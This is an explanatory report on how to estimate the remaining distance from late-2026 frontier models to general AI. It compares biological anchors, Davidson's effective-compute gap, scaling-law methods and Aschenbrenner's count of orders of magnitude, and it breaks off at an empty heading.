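# How much progress remains between current frontier models and general AI, and how to estimate it

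## What it means to ask how far away general AI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The closest systems today are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most of them grew out of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Researchers disagree about how much work remains between the frontier models of late 2026 and AGI. One way to frame the disagreement is to ask whether the remaining effort is smaller or larger than the effort that has already gone into these models.

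The question of how far away general AI is has no answer until someone chooses a threshold and a unit of effort. The threshold is what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. The unit could be years, money, arithmetic operations, working hours or something else. Two people who agree on every fact about current models can still give opposite answers if they choose different thresholds or units.

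### What went into today's models

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of connections whose strengths change during training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, the network makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples (for text, it usually predicts the next word), and the training process corrects the connections whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge.

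Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so the reward need not depend on human judgement. Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. "Reasoning" models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and on hard problems more steps tend to produce better answers. By early 2026 these later stages accounted for a growing share of improvement, as Bengio and colleagues report, while larger pre-training runs continued to help.

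Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest part of this effort to count. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of publicly known size was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But these figures count only the runs that produced named models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each used most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

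Spending has grown on a similar curve. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These totals overstate spending on research because they include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and serving customers each used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

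People and ideas are harder to count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth in AI-laboratory headcount of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT. The number of ideas that mattered most may be very small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) broke down the gains in training efficiency between older language models and those of 2023. One design change, from the LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence) to the transformer (which weighs all parts of a passage against each other), accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

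### Where the threshold lies

Definitions of AGI fall into a few families. The most modest requires a system to match the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult across the main areas of cognition. A more demanding, work-based family requires a system to do any task that a person could do on a computer. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a version of this, in which AI can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary adjustments profitable and could make them within a year. The most demanding family requires AI to equal or beat the best human experts at virtually everything cognitive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this standard also covers learning new skills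 and adapting to unfamiliar situations.

Companies' own definitions often fit more than one of these families. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists several. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", Google describes AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft describes AI that matches human performance at all tasks. The humans in these definitions could be the best person for each task, an average person or one picked at random. Going from "most" tasks to "all" is also a large step, because the remaining tasks are presumably the hardest for AI.

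Small differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that outperform humans at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how the questions were framed more than a difference between two technologies. Forecasters also disagree partly because some are predicting when a capable system will first exist, while others are predicting when it will be widely deployed or visibly affect the economy.

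The same model can therefore be past one threshold and short of another. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could already ask them for an open-ended range of things. By that standard no distance remains, and AGI had existed for years when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model may have reached it. AI still seems to fall short of the expert standard. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, which suggested that AI still struggles to learn from experience, and a system that cannot do this well does not match top experts at everything. Musser points out that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the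 early language models were general but not very good.

### Which unit to count in

Most people want the distance to general AI in calendar years, but years are the least informative unit for measuring effort, because the field might spend $500 million in one year and $50 billion in another. Researcher-years account for the size of the workforce. However, AI now does part of the work, so a researcher-year in 2026 may contain much more work than one in 2020. Test scores are easy to collect, but the step from 80 to 90 may be harder or easier than the step from 40 to 50. One can also count missing ideas. If general AI needs one more invention on the scale of the transformer, the distance is one idea, but that count doesn't show whether the invention will take a month or twenty years.

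Training compute is a more exact unit. Its weakness is that the same number of operations buys more capability every year. Algorithmic progress is the usual name for this: improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute. Better data often counts towards it too. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

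Suppose a developer uses 100 times the compute of an earlier run, with methods that need only a tenth as much compute for the same result. Effective compute has then grown 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The efficiency term is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times by tracking the model that reaches a given level of capability with the least compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6 times. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach holds data and model size fixed, while the higher estimates include gains from better data and post-training.

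A deeper difficulty is that the two terms of the product, compute and algorithmic efficiency, depend on each other. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, as Epoch AI notes. Some of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new methods may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs grow. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so any estimate of the effect's size in today's models is an extrapolation. If the effect does hold there, better algorithms would eventually stop raising capabilities when compute is held constant, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

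### How the unit can reverse the answer

Suppose each generation of models uses ten times the compute of the last, five generations exist, and the sixth will be AGI. If the first used one unit of compute, the five together have used 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 units, and the sixth will use 100,000, about nine times as much. Measured in raw compute, 90% of the effort lies ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold larger generation counts as one step, five of the six steps, or more than 80%, are already complete.

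Both statements are correct. The raw result follows from exponential growth. If each generation uses *g* times the compute of the one before, the newest uses about *g* − 1 times as much as all its predecessors combined. So whenever *g* is greater than two, most of the effort, measured in raw compute, is still to come, even if AGI is only one generation away.

The logarithmic count has a weakness too: it lacks a natural starting point. "One step in six" depends on which model counts as the first generation, and starting with the small neural networks of earlier decades would make the progress so far a larger share of the total. The count also assumes that equal multiplications of compute bring roughly equal gains in ability, which is an empirical claim.

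The remaining gap in compute can be measured as a raw amount or as a number of tenfold increases. The raw amount matters to anyone who has to find the money, chips and electricity. The number of tenfold increases is usually better for estimating when general AI will arrive, because compute has grown by a roughly constant factor each year. At fivefold growth per year, each tenfold increase takes about 17 months, as long as someone can pay for it.

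### Distance and speed

Once the threshold and unit are fixed, the basic relation is simple:

time left ≈ remaining distance ÷ average speed

Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Human investment alone would cover about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so this would take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years. When he let AI take over part of the research along the way, it fell to 5 years, and the median over many runs with varied assumptions was 3. In his best-guess case, the time fell from 12 years to 5 only because progress was faster, since the distance stayed the same.

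Uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes it uncertain how fast the gap will close. Compute growth of five times a year closes 0.7 orders of magnitude annually. If algorithmic efficiency also improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 4.4 years to close. If it improves by a factor of 10 a year, the same gap takes about 2.4 years.

Progress can slow down or speed up sharply, so being halfway to general AI can be a poor guide to how much time remains. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That source of growth may end around 2027, when Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a case where progress speeds up between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists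 in every field. The first half of that distance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the model assumes that research at the end runs ten times as fast for the same compute.

The distance to general AI can also change. It grows if people raise the threshold, or if models turn out to lack a necessary ability that nobody had tested. A better training method shortens the distance measured in raw compute, because less compute is then needed to reach the threshold. Effective compute already adjusts for better methods, so in that unit the improvement counts as faster progress, and an estimate that also shortens the distance counts it twice.

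Researchers have tried to quantify the distance or the speed in at least nine ways. The biological anchors method estimates how much compute AGI might need from how much computation a human brain performs. Another method counts orders of magnitude from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and uses the leaps between past models to estimate future ones. A third splits general intelligence into ten abilities and scores each model against a well-educated adult. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which the gap would be a number of points if AGI's score were known. Time horizons measure the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how many hours a skilled human would need, and express the gap in doublings. Work on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on continual learning (lasting learning after deployment) examines abilities that models may lack altogether. Driverless cars are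 a precedent for how long it can take a technology to go from impressive to reliable. The AI Futures Model simulates the automation of AI research to convert a remaining distance into a date. For evidence about the speed itself, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed in 2026 how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

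## Biological anchors: a compute requirement taken from the brain

The human brain is the clearest example of general intelligence, so one way to estimate how much computation AGI needs is to start from how much the brain performs. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this approach to forecast transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She defined TAI as a model that raises world economic growth from 3% a year to roughly 30%. She thought a model could do this only if it replaced people across a wide range of jobs or did the hardest parts of science and engineering, which in practice puts her threshold close to AGI.

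Cotra asked how much training compute would have been enough with 2020 methods if researchers had suddenly been given the hardware and a few years to design the training run. Fixing the methods at one date separates how hard the problem is from how fast the field is getting better at it.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. She judged the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many operations, or 10¹⁶ for each second of thinking at human speed. Networks of a given design perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter (an adjustable connection strength). She used that ratio to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of connections in the brain.

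Larger models need more training data. Cotra used this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, P is the number of parameters and K is a constant, so K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples. H is the "effective horizon length", meaning how many seconds of experience go by in each example before the training process can tell whether the model did well. It is about one second for predicting the next word, and it could be months for learning a profession. (The time horizons used to measure trained models are a different quantity.)

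Cotra illustrated the formula with a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that learning a game takes an hour, so H is 3,600. She also assumed that a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size would be enough, with F at 10¹¹ and P at 3 × 10⁹. With K at 1,700, the model needs about 65 billion hour-long examples. The total is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she estimated would cost $200 million.

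Cotra's biggest uncertainty was the horizon length for a transformative model, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The case for a long horizon starts with the fact that machines learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had processed as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, but it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need examples of similar length. The case for a short horizon is that developers can reward good intermediate steps, have the model imitate experts or break a long decision into brief pieces of reasoning. Some skills learned on short problems also carry over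 to long ones.

Cotra also made three estimates by other methods. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ in total. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because machines need far more examples than children do. She then raised it again, to about 10²⁸, because companies could already afford the lower amounts and had not produced anything transformative.

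The evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor resembled a tiny worm, that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, and that each performed 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon, but reduces the number of parameters to match the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA.

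| Hypothesis | Median requirement, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon (median 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon (median 1 year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement and acknowledged that other people's intuitions would give different weights. She combined the weighted distribution with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

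Two years later her median had moved to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she explained that she had lowered her requirement to a model that could automate most machine-learning research, because it would soon produce better models that could automate everything else. Such a model might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made the short horizon more plausible.

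### How much is left, and how much is done

The remaining gap can be estimated by subtracting the progress made so far from the compute requirement. The medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ is a reasonable central requirement, since Cotra gave it the most weight and the middle of her combined distribution falls near it. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, can represent the 2026 frontier. For algorithmic progress, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses an Epoch AI figure of 3.0 times a year, which compounds to about 730 times over six years.

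We can measure progress so far starting from GPT-2 in 2019. Davidson estimates that GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's. GPT-3 used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so GPT-2 used about 10²¹.

| Quantity | Orders of magnitude | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement with 2020 methods | 34.5 | Guess |
| Grok 4's training compute | 26.7 | Outside estimate |
| Algorithmic progress, 2020–2026 | 2.9 | Disputed estimate |
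| **Remaining: 34.5 − 26.7 − 2.9** | **4.9** | |
| GPT-2's training compute | 21.0 | Outside estimate |
| Algorithmic progress, 2019–2026 | 3.3 | Disputed estimate |
| **Covered: 26.7 − 21.0 + 3.3** | **9.0** | |

On these numbers, compute still has to grow by a little over half as many orders of magnitude as it has grown since GPT-2, which means that nearly all of the required operations are still to come.

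The result depends most on the requirement, which is also the least certain number in the table. Only 1.4 orders of magnitude remain with the short-horizon figure, compared with 8.4 with the long-horizon figure, almost as many as the field has covered, and 11.4 with the evolution anchor. The remaining distance is larger than the distance covered only if the requirement exceeds about 4 × 10³⁸. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would be sufficient, so by her estimates the field has probably covered more than half of the distance.

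The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can also change whether the field has covered more orders of magnitude than remain. At Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 times a year, the field has covered 7.1 and 6.6 remain. At Epoch AI's more recent best guess of 10 times a year, it has covered 12.7 and 1.8 remain. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve only every two and a half years. At that rate, the field would have covered 6.5 orders of magnitude and 7.1 would remain.

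The 4.9 is probably slightly too low for another reason. Because methods have improved over six years, a training run the size of Grok 4's is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ operations using 2020 methods. That is some 40 times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. Cotra ruled out requirements below the largest training run of 2019 on the same grounds. Repeating that step today shifts weight from the hypotheses that require the least compute to those that require more, which raises the central requirement.

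### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of requirements but added an intermediate milestone, AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value). In his best-guess scenario, training AI to reach that milestone takes 10³² operations using 2020 algorithms, and full automation takes 10³⁶. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the "effective FLOP gap". Cotra's model had no intermediate milestone, so it left out the possibility that partly capable AI speeds up the remaining research. Davidson included that effect and higher spending, and his median date was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for her model.

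Davidson's four orders of magnitude are a compromise between clues that imply gaps of different sizes. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held for much larger brains, a brain ten times as large would score about 120 points higher, which Davidson considered enough to cross the whole gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, so this clue suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. From language models, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap would take two more improvements as big as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or five orders of magnitude in total. If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but the rest need long horizons, the gap is larger still.

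The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities develop unevenly. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter companion to Davidson's report, points out that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. AI could likewise use its memory, speed and huge supply of examples to take over a fifth of today's tasks, and still be far from automating the tasks where those strengths help little.

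Davidson's four-order gap between the 20% milestone and full automation gives a second way to estimate what remains in 2026. If his figures are right, a frontier run worth 4 × 10²⁹ operations is 2.4 orders of magnitude short of the 20% milestone and 6.4 short of full automation. Someone who believes that current models can already readily do a fifth of cognitive work should conclude that his 10³² figure for that milestone was too high and, if the gap is sound, that at most four orders of magnitude remain. But it is hard to tell whether current models can do this, because "readily" allows for adjustments that few organisations have tried to make.

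### Replacing the brain with scaling laws

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the compute requirement without using the brain. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, relies on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its size and data increase. The error has a minimum above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The error beyond that minimum measures how much the model's writing differs, word by word, from human writing.

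Imagine a judge who reads a text and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each word provides a little evidence, and on average the amount equals the model's excess error, D. An ideal judge who wants odds of nine to one has to read about ln(9) ÷ D words. A human judge misses much of the evidence and needs *s* times as many:

words needed ≈ s × ln(9) ÷ D

More compute lowers D, so the judge needs a longer text to tell the model's writing from a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if an expert could not tell a model's scientific papers from real ones after reading a whole paper, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. A model could also be competent without being a good imitator, as a Go program is when it plays unlike any human, so the method gives a soft upper limit on the compute required.

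The method's weak point is that the excess error falls slowly as compute grows. Under the 2022 scaling law that Barnett and Besiroglu use, a model needs six to seven more orders of magnitude of compute to fool the judge for ten times as long, so even small uncertainties about the judge make the compute requirement very uncertain. They thought human judges might be 10 to 289 times slower than ideal ones, and that range alone changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The necessary length of text, which they put between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens (words or parts of words), changes it by a similar amount. They suggested experiments to measure how slow human judges are, and described their own distribution as preliminary.

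Supporters of the approach still adjust its output by judgement. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, its author gives a personal estimate of about 10³² operations with 2023 methods, give or take three orders of magnitude. Subtracting Grok 4's compute and three years of progress at 3.0 times a year leaves 3.9 orders of magnitude. This is close to the 4.9 from Cotra's central figure, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since both are informed judgements about the same technology.

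### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's method altogether. He saw no reason to trust the anchors, because the amount of compute a brain uses on a problem may be a poor guide to how much a machine needs. He also expected researchers to discover new kinds of algorithm that a steady rate of efficiency gains could not represent. Similarly, building an aeroplane was routine by 1920, though nobody could have built one in 1900 by adding more of what was then available.

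A 2022 finding shows the problem with fixing a model's size by analogy to the brain. Researchers found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that data should grow in proportion to parameters. Following this rule produced better models with the same compute. But it raises the compute requirement in Cotra's formula, because the formula bases the model's size on the brain, and a model of that size now needs more data. One reader of her update objected that a better training method can only bring AGI closer. Another argued that the brain may be larger than an efficient machine would need to be, because an animal can get more data only by living longer, while a developer can collect more text.

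Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made about how transformative AI would arrive. He had already argued, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is valuable for setting limits on timelines. This is a fair defence of the original report, which showed that transformative AI within the century was likely under a wide range of assumptions. But the limits are less helpful for measuring how much progress remains, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Current models have already passed the lower anchor, and the gap between them and the upper one is larger than the gap between GPT-2 and them.

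Other critics accepted the anchors but disputed how Cotra combined them. In a review of the draft report, the economist David Roodman mainly criticised her "ecumenical" approach. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the safety organisation Apollo Research, ran the same model with his own weights and inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. Alexander replied that the weights mattered less than they seemed to, since the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes Cotra's date. This answers the complaint about averaging but leaves open whether a brain-sized model is the right starting point.

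Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued against short timelines in a different way in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They listed ten things that must all happen and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened. Researchers must invent the algorithms (60%), AI must learn faster than humans do (40%), and running it must cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work (16%). The world must also produce cheap, capable robots (60%) and far more chips and electricity (46%). The other five steps are avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

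Multiplying many moderate probabilities always gives a small number, so the conclusion is only as reliable as each conditional estimate. Once the algorithms for AGI existed, there would be a powerful incentive to build chips and cut running costs, and people who estimate such steps one by one tend to underrate how much one success raises the odds of the next. If each of the five technical steps had a 90% chance, the same calculation would give about 22%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require robots, because their threshold includes physical work. Removing that step, for AGI in the cognitive sense, only raises their answer to 0.7%. Their argument does account for running costs, which a training requirement leaves out. A model can exist and still be too expensive to run in place of people.

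### How the estimates have fared

Six years of data show one large error in Cotra's forecast. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had studied less than any other part of her model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two and a half years because she expected slower progress on transformative AI than on a narrow, well-defined test, but progress at the frontier turned out to be faster.

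When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's forecast for AGI moved to 2030. The subtraction above gives a similar answer, since 4.9 orders of magnitude take a little under five years at 10.7-fold annual growth. Alexander takes this as a sign that the framework was basically sound and that one bad input made its forecast wrong. He also notes that by early 2026 the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, and that progress had mostly followed the scaling laws.

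*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute required for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. No one can know before AGI exists that the estimate was seriously wrong, but the objection identifies a weakness in Alexander's case. The new figures correct only the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms, which can be measured each year. The only evidence so far about the requirement is that about 4 × 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms have not been enough. A 2030 date matches what many forecasters now expect, but it still depends on the requirement Cotra chose in 2020.

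## Counting orders of magnitude from GPT-2 onward

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the remaining gap from past progress between models rather than from the brain. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (June 2024), he argued that AGI was about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, and that the field would probably cover that distance by the end of 2027. His threshold for AGI was AI that could do essentially any job a person can do remotely, including the work of an AI researcher.

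He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could produce a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He compared GPT-3 to a primary-school child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright secondary-school student who beat most others in exams. Another leap of the same size might produce something like a PhD-level expert. He called the comparison highly imperfect, but the forecast depends on it to link a quantity of compute to a level of ability.

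### The sum

Aschenbrenner took Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is growth of 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. (His figure for GPT-2 is about four times the one derived earlier from Davidson's ratio, a difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude.) He added one to two orders of magnitude for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

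For the four years after GPT-4 he extended the trends:

0.5 a year from compute + 0.5 a year from algorithms = 1 a year, or 4 by the end of 2027

He estimated 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about 5. The trends alone give about 4, so reaching 5 would require compute to grow by three orders of magnitude instead of two, which he thought plausible if companies built computing clusters costing more than $100 billion.

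### Unhobbling

The sum covers only base models, the networks that come out of pre-training. Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Early language models had to answer hard maths problems without working through them, and a person under that restriction would also do badly. Getting the models to write out intermediate steps removed the restriction, and he estimated that this helped on reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. Raters liked the answers of a small model trained on human ratings as much as those of a model 100 times its size without that training. On METR's tests of independent work, GPT-4's base model scored 5%, the released version 20%, and a later version with better tools and training nearly 40%.

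He thought three more changes would turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague. Models would need the background a new employee picks up in the first few weeks, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and the ability to work on one problem for much longer. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months. Experiments with the board game Hex had shown that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training computation. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more computation spent thinking would replace about three of training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

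He left unhobbling out of the sum because it is hard to express in orders of magnitude. He is therefore claiming that five orders of magnitude, together with a set of unhobbling changes, would be enough.

### How the forecast has fared

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has passed Grok 4 as the model with the largest publicly estimated training run. Our World in Data estimates that its training used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 1.4 to 2.1 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's. The expected increase over the three and a half years between the two releases would be 1.75 orders of magnitude on Aschenbrenner's trend. The largest actual training run may be bigger, since about half of the notable models in the data, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

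The totals also combine pre-training with later stages of training, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Reinforcement learning probably makes up far more of Astra's total than of GPT-4's, so pre-training compute has presumably grown by less than the headline figure.

Algorithmic progress is harder to assess. A rate of 3.0 times a year adds 1.7 orders of magnitude over the same period, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner forecast. Gundlach's rate of 1.6 times a year adds 0.7, and Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10 times a year adds 3.5. Epoch AI's figure overstates algorithmic progress as Aschenbrenner defined it, because it includes gains from post-training, which he counted separately as unhobbling.

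| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast, GPT-4 to end of 2027 | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 1.4–2.1 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1.7 (0.7–3.5) |
| **Total** | **4.5–6** | **3–6** | **3.1–3.8 (2.1–5.6)** |

So the count is roughly on schedule. If five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 are enough, only 1.2 to 1.9 remained when Astra came out. Cotra's central requirement, which is based on the brain, leaves 4.6 orders of magnitude when measured from Astra instead of Grok 4. The name "GPT-6" makes the progress in compute look larger than it was. Each earlier generation used about 100 times the raw compute of the one before, and two more steps of that size would have taken about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 200 times what Astra used.

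The predictions about agents have also held up fairly well. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, three months after the essay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Early testers, writing in Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could choose and train other models, label data and debug whole systems, and that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread.

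Aschenbrenner correctly forecast that models would think for longer, but his conversion of tokens into human working time has not held up. He equated millions of tokens with months of work, assuming that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, Astra's billion tokens would equal some 80 years of full-time work, and nobody suggests that it does that much in one thread.

The full remote colleague that Aschenbrenner predicted has not arrived, though his deadline is still a year away. Two months after Astra's launch, Epoch AI tried six models, including the updated GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

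### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The best public record of algorithmic progress is in image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Leading companies no longer publish the equivalent figures for language models, so outsiders have to reconstruct them.

GPT-3 is a useful case because its original cost is known. OpenAI ran 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days. An estimate from early 2024 works out what a comparable model would have needed by then, by combining the savings from separate improvements:

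| Improvement since GPT-3 | Median saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Refinements to the transformer | 2.5× |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each word) | 2.5× |
| Unpublished methods at OpenAI | 3.5× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.0× |
| Better data | 2.2× |

Each saving is the middle of a wide range, and sampling from the ranges gives a combined saving of about 170-fold. Over four years, that is an annual saving of 3.6-fold, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. With better use of the chips as well, the run would have taken under an hour on a cluster of the same nominal power.

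The largest entry in the table is a guess about secret methods. Refinements to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of six in small experiments, but this is lowered to 2.5 in the estimate because such savings often shrink in larger models. Epoch AI's figures at the time implied only a 28-fold reduction over the same four years.

The measured gain also depends on the test. If a developer adds a lot of artificial programming examples to the training data, the compute needed for a given score will fall more on a coding test than on a test of general knowledge. No amount of compute would have enabled GPT-3 to interpret images, so the measured gain on an image test would be infinite.

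Efficiency measurements miss some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep ever larger clusters busy. If they succeed, the chips run at the same fraction of their top speed as before, so measured efficiency stays flat. But many efficiency gains apply only to certain abilities or model sizes. A sceptic could reasonably put the gains that hold over many orders of magnitude at only about 1.5 times a year, which is close to Gundlach's result.

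### Why the falling price of a test score is a different quantity

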